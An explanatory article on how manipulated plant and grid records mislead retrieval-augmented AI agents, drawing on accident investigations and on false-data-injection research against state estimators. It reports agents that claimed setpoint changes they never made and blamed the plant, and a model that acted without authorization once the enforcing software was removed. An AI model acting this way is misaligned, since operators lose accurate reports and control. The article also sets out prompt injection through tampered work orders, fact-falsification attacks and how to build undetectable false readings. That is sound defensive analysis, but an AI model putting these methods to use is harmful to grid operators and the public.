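# Manipulated operational history and the decisions of retrieval-augmented agents in industrial plants and power grids

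## What is operational history, and how does an AI agent come to rely on it?

Operational history is the stored record of how an industrial plant or a power grid has run. It includes measurements such as levels, flows and voltages, along with alarms, operators' logs, maintenance records and notes of past decisions. Engineers use it to work out why a machine stopped or when a part will wear out. Companies and researchers now also give these records to AI agents, programs that use large language models to read data, reason about it and recommend or take an action.

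Such an agent can reason well and still be dangerous if the history it reads is false. Engineers have studied false measurements in control systems for many years, and security researchers have studied how planted text misleads language models. An agent that relies on plant records is exposed to both problems.

### From a sensor to a decision

A level sensor in a four-metre-tall water tank turns the height of the water into an electrical signal. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that switches pumps and valves, samples the signal as a raw integer, say 2,540 on a scale that ends at 4,095. That is 62% of full scale, or 2.48 metres. The conversion to metres depends on a scale that a person had to enter at some point. If an engineer entered the tank's height as five metres, the same integer from the same healthy sensor becomes 3.10 metres, both today and on every earlier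 day in the archive.

The controller uses the value, for instance, to stop the inlet pump at a set height. It also sends the value to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which shows it on the operators' screens under a name, called a tag. Measurements and event records that equipment or software sends automatically like this are called telemetry. Within the plant, the value ends up in the historian, a database that stores time-stamped measurements for later use.

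Engineers often draw these stages as the Purdue Model, a stack with field devices at level 0, controllers at 1, supervisory screens at 2, historians at 3 and the business network at 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, puts the typical language model at levels 4 and 5, potentially working on exported data. An agent working on exported data reads a copy of the historian's records, which are themselves copies of readings from lower levels.

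The server that records a plant's history can also host its AI assistant. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes this arrangement at a Korea Institute of Energy Research test plant for very dry air, where a server beside the plant logs every point about every 15 seconds. The paper also measures how much an agent depends on the labels attached to the numbers. Four open-weight models worked through nine reading and diagnosis tasks built from the plant's records, each with a tempting misreading. In some trials, the models received only controller addresses and raw integers. Adding tag names, units and quality flags raised the share of trials that avoided the misreading by 54.6 percentage points, to about 60%. So a wrong label can presumably do as much harm as a wrong number, even if every stored value is accurate.

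Errors also spread through calculation. The Korean plant computes 16 further quantities from its measured points. One assumed value for atmospheric pressure is used in four of them, and two assumptions about flow sensors are used in six.

Suppose an operator asks the agent whether the tank has room for another metre of water. The agent fetches a level of 2.48 metres from the historian, adds one, compares 3.48 with 4 and answers yes. If the water is actually at 3.3 metres, adding another metre will make the tank overflow. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would still approve the answer, because the arithmetic is correct.

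### The records beside the numbers

An agent reads written records as well as measurements. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built agents that plan a recovery after a fault in a process plant. These agents use levels, flows, pressures, valve states and pump speeds, along with batch logs, alarms, operating limits and lists of interlocks, which are automatic rules that block unsafe combinations of actions. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) adds process manuals, training documents, maintenance logs and work orders to these sources, and describes reading them all as a gigantic task for engineers. A work order tells a maintenance crew what to do and later serves as evidence that they did it.

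These written records contain information that the measurements lack, especially reasons and warnings. At the Korean plant, for example, one dew-point sensor reads high, and the operators do not use it for judgments. The relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly runs. A status flag that shows normal operation can hide an abnormal cycle in the drying unit. Sometimes only the written record remains. For two of the four incidents in their tests, Joo and Kim had to reconstruct the data from the operating journal because the incidents predated the oldest data in the measurement database.

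An agent may also keep a memory of notes from its own earlier work. According to the survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026), memory helps such agents stay coherent from one reasoning step to the next. Each saved note also becomes another record the agent can retrieve. If an agent notes that raising a setpoint (the target value a controller tries to hold) fixed a fault, it may find and act on that note the next time the fault appears.

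### How retrieval works

The Korean plant's journal and documents total about 1.5 million characters and grow every year, so giving all of them to a model for each question is impractical. A retrieval-augmented agent instead searches the stored material and adds what it finds to its input before making a recommendation or acting.

The operator first asks a question in plain language, and the software or the model turns it into a search. For numerical data, the search is usually a database query. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring* (2026) describes a system for local grids with large batteries that translates an operator's question into SQL, the standard query language for databases. The system validates each query, allows only read operations and limits the search to predefined views of the telemetry. The answer might be a ranked list of voltage violations over a chosen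 period.

Text needs a different kind of search. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, give the example of a factory with five years of maintenance logs. A pump fails, and the engineers want to find every similar failure, but technicians have described the same fault in different words. A language model that compares meanings can find entries that a keyword search would miss. However, it ranks entries by how closely they resemble the question, and a false entry about a failed pump resembles it as closely as a true one.

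Software then inserts the retrieved rows and passages into the model's input, alongside the operator's request and the developer's instructions. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and there is still no reliable way to keep data and instructions apart within that sequence. The model then writes an answer or issues a command, such as a new setpoint.

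Whether a model uses plant records depends a good deal on who decides to search for them. When Joo and Kim left the plant's documents behind a search tool, the models called the tool in only 21 of 108 trials. In a further experiment, they removed lessons from past incidents from the prompt but left them in the searchable journal. In the two tasks whose lessons were already written into the plant's knowledge files, average scores fell from 0.885 to 0.642 and from 1.019 to 0.856 (bonus points allow a score above 1). Scores recovered when they put the journal entry itself into the prompt. All of these lessons were true. A false lesson in the same position would probably influence the models about as much, but Joo and Kim did not test one.

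### Three ways retrieved material can mislead

The simplest manipulation is a false number. For example, the historian records a water level of 2.48 metres when the actual level is 3.3 metres. The difference need not be large. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated false telemetry from 26 solar installations on a model of a local distribution grid. In the median case, the largest change to any reported voltage was 0.53%, which was enough to make unsafe requests look safe.

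A false account of what worked before may not be an attack. Joo and Kim let agents adjust their real plant in 14 runs, and in at least four, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while it reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and it blamed the plant. If someone had filed those reports as a shift log, the next reader would have learned what supposedly worked from actions that never took place.

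The remaining possibility is an instruction disguised as data, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order containing an instruction for an agent to open a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command is correctly formatted but could still cut off part of the network or overload another line. Equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and alarm notes could all contain such instructions.

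Text filters address only this last problem, and only partly. Rafy simulated a source of grid actions whose proposals were unsafe in 84.2% of attacked trials. With a simple filter that looked for four visible markers of injection, unsafe proposals went through in 42%. The filter missed obfuscated wording and poisoned procedures. Because Rafy chose both the rate of unsafe proposals and the markers, the figures illustrate how a filter depends on phrasing but are weak evidence of how well real filters work.

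Even a perfect filter of this kind would be useless against a false number. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) defines the attack as an instruction injected into untrusted data, so such a filter has to find an instruction. The figure 2.48 contains none. It has the same format, unit and time stamp as a true reading, and on another day it might be one. Only something outside the figure can contradict it, such as a second instrument, a flow record that does not add up, or a person with a dipstick. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. It separates "attribution confusion", where an agent mistakes data for a command, from "judgment manipulation", where the agent makes no such mistake but needs the data to decide, and the data steer the decision. A false account of past success mostly belongs in the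 second category because, although it consists of words, it need not contain a command.

Some evidence suggests that models resist open commands better than false content. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, planted text in the material that five models used to write industrial documents, including work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. Claude Sonnet obeyed none of the planted commands to override its instructions, but 45% of the attempts to falsify a fact succeeded. With GPT-4o, the override commands succeeded 30% of the time and falsification 100%. In the work-order task, the averages across all five models were 58% for override commands and 97% for falsification.

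These numbers do not isolate the effect of a bare false value, because many of the falsifying texts also stated that a fact was wrong and needed changing, which makes them partly instructions. Most of the models were also small or old by late 2026, and the paper gives the version of Claude Sonnet as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. Still, the test suggests that models treat a planted "correction" more like ordinary work than they do a planted order.

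### What agents do in plants and grids now

Much of the current use of AI in plants and grids is advisory. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electric utilities use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first and to forecast demand. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for tools that help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) reports that engineers at two gas power plants use an assistant to investigate alarms and emergency shutdowns, and that it can read the alarm server and the historian but cannot write to the control system.

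Control rooms may get something in between. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built on a computer model of the Greek transmission network. The language model chooses analysis tools and fills in their settings, other software does the calculations, and any action with side effects waits for an operator's approval. These rules held in all 1,416 runs of a test with four language models. When the researchers removed the software that enforced them, the same model went ahead without authorization in all 45 runs that required approval. The limit on the agent's authority therefore came from the surrounding software. That software also copies every number the operator sees from the calculated results, which prevents the model from inventing figures. It cannot ensure that the underlying measurements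 are accurate, and Mylonas and colleagues note that their inputs may be uncertain.

Some agents have authority to act, mostly in research so far. Of the five earlier grid systems that Rafy compares, four can execute actions such as dispatching generators or correcting violations of grid limits, and the fifth only answers questions and draws charts. The fault-recovery agents of Vyas and colleagues propose commands and setpoint changes, which deterministic checks test in simulation. If no acceptable plan emerges in time, a safety system takes over. These agents were tested only on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor.

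Joo and Kim went further and let agents change setpoints on working equipment. The agents brought the controlled temperature or dew point into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. A safety layer, which is a program outside the agent, received 61 commands and refused 25. It checks whether the agent may change that setpoint, whether the value is in range, whether a person has recently intervened, and whether the change is too large or too soon after the last one. It doesn't check whether the readings behind the command were true, so a modest, permitted change based on a false reading would pass.

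Advice and action are also less separate in practice than in a system's design. Rafy warns that repeated suggestions can create automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes. If an operator approves almost everything, an action based on a false record can reach the equipment with human approval. The cause may also be hard to find. One expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used or why it had acted.

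### Who can change a record

In the grids that Xia studies, readings from solar installations reach the grid operator through equipment vendors' cloud services and through aggregators, companies that manage many small generators together. An outside attacker who controls one of those services can alter the readings without entering the plant or accessing the operator's network. Xia cites a 2025 security study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors.

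Many other people write operational history as part of their jobs. Suppliers provide data sheets, technicians close work orders, and engineers edit the equipment register. Any of them could enter something false on purpose, but they probably do so far more often by mistake. Xia's list of honest errors includes a solar unit recorded on the wrong one of a grid's three phases, a regulator setting reported one step too low, and a bank of capacitors (devices that support the voltage) listed as off while it was on. Such mistakes are common enough in distribution grids that working out the correct phases from meter data is a research topic. Equipment also adds errors. At the Korean plant, a humidity reading held at 0% set off a chain of shutdowns.

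A defender usually cannot tell from the data alone whether an error is malicious or accidental. Xia therefore requires a safety check to cope with both. A defender can often establish the data's provenance, the record of which instruments, systems and people it came through. Suppose the agent at the water tank retrieves the level from the historian, a screenshot of the operators' display and a line in the shift log, and all three give 2.48 metres. If the operator copied the log entry from the display, all three records come from the same sensor, and their agreement is no extra evidence that the level is correct. A colleague who lowers a measuring tape into the tank supplies a reading with a different provenance. But the old error recurs if someone converts that reading into a percentage using the wrong tank height from the equipment register.

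## Have false plant records led to dangerous decisions before?

Yes, and the best-documented cases involved no attacker. Operators at two oil refineries and the coordinators of a large power grid made serious mistakes because they misunderstood the state of their equipment. Official investigators later worked out what the instruments had shown and what was really happening. None of them used an AI agent, but an agent reading plant records would face the same problem as these operators and coordinators.

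### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled its 52-metre tower for separating hydrocarbons, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and ignited. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives both the liquid level in the tower shown on the operator's screen and the level that investigators calculated afterwards.

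| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.64 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. It calculated the level from how strongly the liquid lifted a body hanging in it. Once the liquid covered the body, adding more did not increase the lift, which then depended only on the liquid's density. A furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so for about three hours the level shown on the operator's screen fell regardless of how much liquid was in the tower.

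The transmitter was also miscalibrated. Technicians should have set it for the density of the hot liquid, but nobody had updated the data sheet since 1975, when the tower belonged to a different process, and the sheet was in an engineer's office, where technicians did not normally see it. With the right setting, the reading would have stayed near 100%, a sign that the level had gone off the scale.

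The operator had reasons to believe the screen. In his experience, the level dropped as the tower heated up. A separately wired alarm should have sounded at 2.4 metres, and he took its silence as confirmation. Another alarm, triggered by the transmitter, had been on since 3:09 a.m., but crews routinely filled the tower past the level that set it off. Residue had made the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, unreadable for years. Leaking isolation valves had delayed repairs to the transmitter and the silent alarm, and probably the cleaning of the sight glass. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

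The flow readings were a better clue. At 10:10 a.m., the meters showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it. The 4,100 figure was false. The operator knew the outlet valve was shut, and CSB concluded that probably nothing was flowing out. But even by the displayed figures, the unit was gaining more than 660 barrels an hour while the tower's displayed level fell. A mass balance would have exposed this conflict, because what enters a vessel minus what leaves it must equal the change in what it holds.

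The night shift had already filled the pipes and heat exchangers, but it logged only that it had brought in some liquid to "pack" the unit. The day operator took this to mean the tower alone, and so for a while could have explained the difference by assuming that the extra liquid was filling the pipes and exchangers.

The control system displayed the flow into the unit on one screen and the flow out on another, and did not calculate a material balance. The startup procedure had no instruction for the operator to calculate one and no explanation of how to do it. CSB concluded that the display made it harder for him to recognize that he needed to send liquid to storage. Its investigators later calculated a material balance and found that the night shift had already filled the tower to 4 metres, well above the top of the transmitter's range.

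A balance would have been much more useful in the three hours before 1:04 p.m. than in the ten minutes after. By 1:04, the outlet was open and the quantity of liquid in the tower had begun to fall. But the liquid was still expanding as it heated, so its surface kept rising until it spilled over at 1:14. A program that tracked only quantity would have shown an improvement during those ten minutes.

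### Repairs on paper

The written records at Texas City were also wrong. The maintenance system contained several closed work orders for the alarm that failed to sound. Maintenance workers told the CSB that nobody had completed the repairs, and one of the orders had no labour or materials charged to it. The refinery let staff close a work order without doing the work.

The startup paperwork was also inaccurate. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians who were checking the critical alarms that there was no time for more checks, then initialled the procedure as if they had finished. A supervisor who had heard that one control valve was stuck signed a statement that all the control valves worked.

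Anyone who relied on these documents would have believed that the alarm had been repaired and the valves tested. Some of the errors could have been found by checking other records, because a repair that used no labour or parts is suspicious. To find out whether the initialled checks had been done, someone would probably have had to ask the technicians.

Accurate history could mislead too. The control system held data from 19 startups between April 2000 and the day of the accident. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Managers did not treat any of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal. An agent searching for precedents would have found that crews usually overfilled the tower without serious consequences. A more careful search would have found warnings, including two startups since 2003 in which the pressure exceeded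 the level at which the relief valves open.

### Milford Haven, 1994

A similar accident had happened 11 years earlier at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a control valve that was shut while the control system indicated it was open. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Their screens gave no adequate overview of the process, and a flood of alarms made it harder to respond.

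A shut valve stops the flow whatever position the screen shows, so flow and level readings on either side of it should have contradicted the display, but someone had to combine those readings to see this. According to CSB, which compares the two accidents, the Milford Haven control system did not calculate a material balance, and the operators did not know how to calculate one themselves. In 1997, HSE recommended that control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, summaries of the material balance, but the Texas City unit still had neither in 2005.

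### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces part of the trouble to false information about which power lines were in service.

MISO coordinated the reliability of the Midwest grid. It used a state estimator, a program that computes a system's most likely condition from a model and many imperfect measurements. At about 12:15 p.m., the program produced a result with too large an error because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good result by 1 p.m. But he had switched off the automatic runs while he worked, and he went to lunch without switching them back on.

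At 2:02 p.m., a second line, Stuart-Atlanta, touched a tree and shut down. MISO's model did not receive that line's status automatically. When staff restarted the automatic runs at about 2:40, the estimator could not reach a solution because the model still included the line, which did not match the measurements from the grid. An engineer identified Stuart-Atlanta as the likely problem, but at 3:09 an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work with the line included. The operator then phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator responsible for the line, and they established that it had shut down. Once staff corrected the status, the estimator worked.

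Unlike the Texas City operator, MISO's staff had a program that compared the records with the physics. The program failed to find a solution, which was a fairly clear warning that something was wrong. They lost time because they trusted a mistaken statement about the line over the measured flows. PJM could settle the question because its information did not come from MISO's model.

Without a working estimator, MISO could not calculate which lines would overload if another one failed, so it could not warn FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio where the blackout began. FirstEnergy's alarm system had stopped working at about 2:14 p.m., and the company's computer staff knew of the trouble but did not tell the operators. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability council NERC, reports that the operators received no new alarms after that time and did not begin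 to suspect a failure for more than 90 minutes. They did not know that a major line had shut down at 3:05. Like the operator at Texas City, they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

In this case the dangerous decision was to do nothing. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the task force's interim report, estimates that by about 3:46 p.m. the only way left to prevent the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did, and it may already have been too late. The chapter also blames MISO for monitoring important power flows with data that were not real-time, though the data may well have been accurate when recorded.

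Correct line data might not have prevented the blackout. The Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system, and the Task Force gives more weight to FirstEnergy's computer failures and to trees touching its lines. With a working estimator, MISO could have seen the danger earlier, but FirstEnergy would still have had to act on the warning.

### Would an AI agent have done better?

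The Texas City operator was responsible for three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. An agent would not have been tired, and it could have subtracted one flow from the other every minute. A few lines of ordinary software could do the same, which is roughly what HSE had recommended. In either case, somebody has to set up the program to check both flows. An agent might not do so unprompted, since Joo and Kim's models seldom searched the plant documents available to them.

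The agent would have received the same false evidence as the operator. The falling level, the silent alarm, the closed work orders and the memory of earlier startups suggested that the tower was safe. Only the flow readings and, later, a rise in pressure suggested otherwise. If the agent had just counted the records on each side, it would probably have made the operator's mistake. At MISO, an agent with no way to contact PJM could have questioned the line's status but might not have been able to confirm it.

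We can learn little from these accidents about how often false records cause harm, because investigators study disasters, not shifts on which an operator noticed that two flows did not match and opened a valve in time.

### Deliberate deception

In all three cases, other evidence could have contradicted the false readings, because nobody had tried to make it agree with them. At Texas City, for example, the level reading was wrong, but the meter on the incoming flow still gave a usable reading. An attacker who wants to mislead an operator has a reason to remove such contradictions. The accidents are therefore good evidence that simple comparisons can catch errors, but much weaker evidence that they can catch attacks.

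The best-known attack of this kind is Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010 and targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It interfered with the centrifuges while the operators saw readings from normal operation. Most public knowledge of it comes from security researchers who analysed the software. No government has published an investigation comparable to CSB's, so it is hard to say what the operators decided because of the false readings, or which other instruments they could have consulted. A measurement that did not pass through the affected controllers might have shown that the readings were false.

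Hackers still pursue this kind of deception. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a group linked to Iran. In 2023, the group put slogans on operators' screens. Unit 42 says the group now alters control logic and fakes the values that operators see, and that its targets include US water utilities. This is evidence that the group intends to deceive operators and is able to, but it does not establish that any operator believed a false value and acted on it.

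*Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a coordinated attack on US water systems in July. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some took their systems offline and switched to manual operation. These precautions are sensible whenever a utility loses confidence in its controls, so they do not imply that anyone falsified readings.

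There appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which falsified process data led plant operators or an AI agent to take a dangerous action. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a case could be hard to recognize. CSB's investigators needed laboratory tests to explain why the Texas City transmitter had given misleading readings. A utility could easily mistake the effects of falsified data for an ordinary malfunction if it cannot reconstruct which data its AI system used. One of Wilden's experts considered this weakness common.

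## How can false measurements pass a state estimator's checks?

In 2003, MISO's state estimator failed when its model disagreed with the measurements. Control centres check for such disagreements each time an estimator runs, using statistical tests that compare the readings with the values the model implies. These tests, called bad-data detection, work well against a broken meter but can fail completely against false readings that are consistent with one another.

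### How an estimator works

The state of a grid is the set of voltages at its buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Each voltage has a magnitude and a phase angle, which describes the timing of its cycle relative to that of a reference bus. If engineers know every voltage, which lines are in service and the electrical properties of those lines, they can calculate the flow of power on each line. A control centre has to do the reverse and estimate the state that best fits many slightly inaccurate readings.

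Engineers write the relationship as

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H converts a state into the readings that perfect meters would give. It depends on the layout of the network and the properties of its lines. This linear version, called the DC power flow model, is an approximation that deals mainly with phase angles. The more accurate AC model replaces Hx with a nonlinear function, h(x).

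The standard method is weighted least squares. For any candidate state, the program calculates the expected readings and subtracts them from the actual ones. It divides each difference by that meter's typical error, which gives accurate meters more influence, then squares the results and adds them up. The estimate, x̂, is the state with the smallest sum. In the linear model, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where the diagonal matrix W holds one divided by each meter's error variance. The AC model instead needs repeated approximations, which sometimes fail to converge.

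The residual is the gap between the readings and the values calculated from the estimate, z − Hx̂. The sum of squares at the best fit, usually written J, combines all the residuals into one number. If the model is correct and the meters have only ordinary random errors, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Its average is then m − n, and engineers can set an alarm limit that unmanipulated data will rarely exceed. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) uses a 14-bus test grid with 68 readings and 27 state variables, which leaves 41 degrees of freedom. The limit is 56.94 if the operator accepts a false alarm in 5% of cases.

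The test depends on having more readings than unknowns. With equal numbers of each, the estimator could fit any set of readings perfectly, and J would always be zero.

A related test helps find the faulty meter by dividing each residual by its expected spread. If the largest result exceeds a limit, the software discards the corresponding reading and runs the estimator again.

### Three meters on one line

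Suppose three meters measure the flow on the same power line, each with a typical error of 1 MW, and the true flow is 100 MW. With three readings and one unknown, the test has two degrees of freedom, so a 5% false-alarm rate puts the limit for J at 5.99. The meters are equally accurate, so the estimate is the average of their readings.

| Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | J | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
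| 99, 100, 101 (all honest) | 100 | 2 | No |
| 109, 100, 101 (one raised by 10) | 103.3 | 48.7 | Yes |
| 109, 110, 101 (two raised by 10) | 106.7 | 48.7 | Yes |
| 109, 110, 111 (all raised by 10) | 110 | 2 | No |

When one reading is false, it has the largest residual. The software discards it and estimates 100.5 MW from the other two, which is close to the true value.

Two false readings still trigger an alarm, but now the correct reading has the largest residual. The software discards it, finds that the remaining two agree, and estimates 109.5 MW. Engineers call such false readings interacting bad data, and by the mid-1980s they had developed more elaborate methods to handle them.

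When all three readings are false by the same amount, the residuals are the same as for the untampered readings. Untampered meters would also give these three readings if the flow really were 110 MW, so no calculation that uses only the three readings can distinguish the two cases.

### The result for whole grids

On a real grid, the meters measure different quantities, so adding the same amount to every reading would usually cause an alarm. But false data can still pass the test if they match some other possible state of the system, as Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in 2009 in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*.

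The proof takes one line. Let c be a change in the state, so that Hc is the change it would cause in the readings. If the false data differ from the honest data by exactly Hc, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the residual of the honest data. If the honest data would have passed, the false data pass too, however large c is. More elaborate tests do not help if they also rely on residuals. All the existing methods, including those for interacting bad data, assumed that bad readings would usually make the residuals large.

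The three researchers then simulated the problem on standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The fullest results are in a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011). The 300-bus grid has 1,122 meters and 300 state variables. False readings from about 10 meters were usually enough to change one chosen variable by a chosen amount without changing the others. Every variable could be changed this way with fewer than 40 meters, or with at most 27 if the other variables were allowed to change. Changing ten chosen variables at once required between 55 and 140 meters.

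In all five grids, an attacker who would accept any undetected error needed to manipulate only four meters. So few are enough because most buses connect to only a few others. A change in the voltage angle at one bus affects the flows on its own lines and the power balance at its neighbours, but doesn't change meter readings elsewhere.

These numbers apply when the attacker can choose which meters to control. When the researchers picked meters at random, an attacker needed to control 30% to 70% of all meters to have a reasonable chance of success.

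### What the result requires

Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged that the attack's conditions are demanding. The attacker must know the current layout of the network, which maintenance and unexpected outages change often. Normally only the control centre has an up-to-date version, and even the coordinator's staff at MISO had the wrong status for a line.

The attacker must also be able to change the specific readings that the attack requires, either at the meters or on the way to the estimator. Access to other readings is of little use. Many meters are in substations with physical protection.

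The proof also assumes the linear model. Nonlinear effects become prominent in large grids, so false data designed for the linear model may have a limited effect there. Even if the data pass every test, people usually take part in the decisions that follow, and an experienced operator might notice something odd.

In 2009 Liu, Ning and Reiter warned that undetected errors could grow in later calculations and lead to "catastrophic impacts". But by 2011 they had concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit these attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". The mathematics had not changed, so disagreements since then have mostly been about how often the conditions for an attack hold and how much harm it would cause.

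### Does a nonlinear model help?

In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) ran an early test on real control-centre software, using a virtual network of 14 substations and 27 buses. The software used a nonlinear estimator and the largest-residual test. When the researchers falsified a single flow reading, the software accepted an error of 20 MW but detected and removed errors above 30 MW.

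They then falsified seven readings from five substations to agree under a simplified linear model. The software raised no bad-data alarm for errors of up to 150 MW on a line with a nominal flow of 260 MW. At 200 MW, the estimator no longer reached a solution. The nonlinearity therefore did limit the attack, but at a much larger error than the researchers had expected.

At 150 MW, the false data increased the number of warnings from 2 to 27 in the control centre's contingency analysis, which predicts what would happen if equipment failed. An operator would probably have noticed, but the natural response would have been to correct a grid problem that did not exist. Teixeira and colleagues also assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of the network and access to several substations, and they remark that someone with such resources could probably do something worse.

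More recent papers disagree about how much protection the AC model gives. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) treats the model's nonlinearity as an advantage for the operator, because an attacker needs to know the operator's own state estimate to match the model exactly, and that estimate is difficult to obtain. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) argues that the limit on detection comes from the physics and applies to AC models as well. Residual tests measure how far a set of readings is from the nearest physically possible set, so they can't detect false readings that are close enough to a possible set.

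Xiao and Weng also show that an attacker can succeed with less knowledge of the network. In their simulations on six grids with 14 to 200 buses, false data derived from past measurements and general knowledge of how AC grids behave passed the standard test about as often as unaltered data. Stored operational history is therefore useful to an attacker even if nobody changes it, because a stolen copy can partly replace a stolen network model. Xiao and Weng point out that utilities increasingly send their measurements to outside analytics platforms, where others might get hold of them. An AI agent that works on exported data could create another copy that needs protection.

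In the same simulations, the test detected more false data when the stored history was shorter, the false changes were larger, or the attacker could alter fewer meters. Below a certain number of meters, the attacks mostly failed. Access to meters therefore remains a real obstacle, perhaps a greater one than knowledge of the network. How many meters a utility should protect, and which ones, is a separate problem of redundancy.

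All of this evidence comes from test grids or virtual networks. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) found that most experiments had assumed linear models, and that most of the attacks it covered had not been tested on commercial-level data. Later AC studies have done more to address the reliance on linear models than the lack of testing on commercial-level data.

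### Changing the network on purpose

A utility can try to make an attacker's knowledge of the network out of date, which engineers call a moving target defence. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust their reactance, a property that affects how power divides among the lines. Changing the reactance changes H, so false data that matched the old network will usually leave residuals when the estimator uses the new H.

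The reactance settings that best expose false data are usually not those that deliver power most cheaply. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) combines modest changes in reactance with machine-learning detectors to try to reduce the added cost. These detectors look for unusual patterns in the readings and can catch false data that leave no residual, but an attacker can disguise data from them too. Chen and colleagues therefore used a changing group of detectors instead of a single one. In simulation, the group alone detected disguised attacks with an accuracy of up to 94.2%, and adding the reactance changes raised this above 99%.

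An attacker may be able to adapt to this defence too. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) warns that someone with partial or delayed knowledge of the settings could learn how the defence behaves by observing it over time. A high detection rate against attackers who know only the old network is therefore weak evidence that the defence would detect attackers who keep observing it.

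### Would an undetected error cause damage?

A wrong estimate can overload a line only if a person or program acts on it. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) simulated this step in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*. False data made demand appear to have moved from one place to another, and software then adjusted the generators to match the false demand. Moderate shifts in apparent demand led to physical line overloads.

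Sankar and Kosut also co-wrote the main sceptical reply, *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). It argues that the earlier simulations left out an important part of how control centres work. Large grids normally follow the N-1 rule, under which the loss of any single line or generator must not overload anything else. Software checks each possible loss and keeps flows low enough that it would not cause an overload.

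The researchers tested this on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. Attacks designed without considering the N-1 rule caused no overloads, even at peak demand. They then assumed a much stronger attacker who knew every rule and setting the control centre used. This attacker still caused no overloads in normal operation, even when the false data could shift apparent demand by up to 90%, which would probably have set off an alarm.

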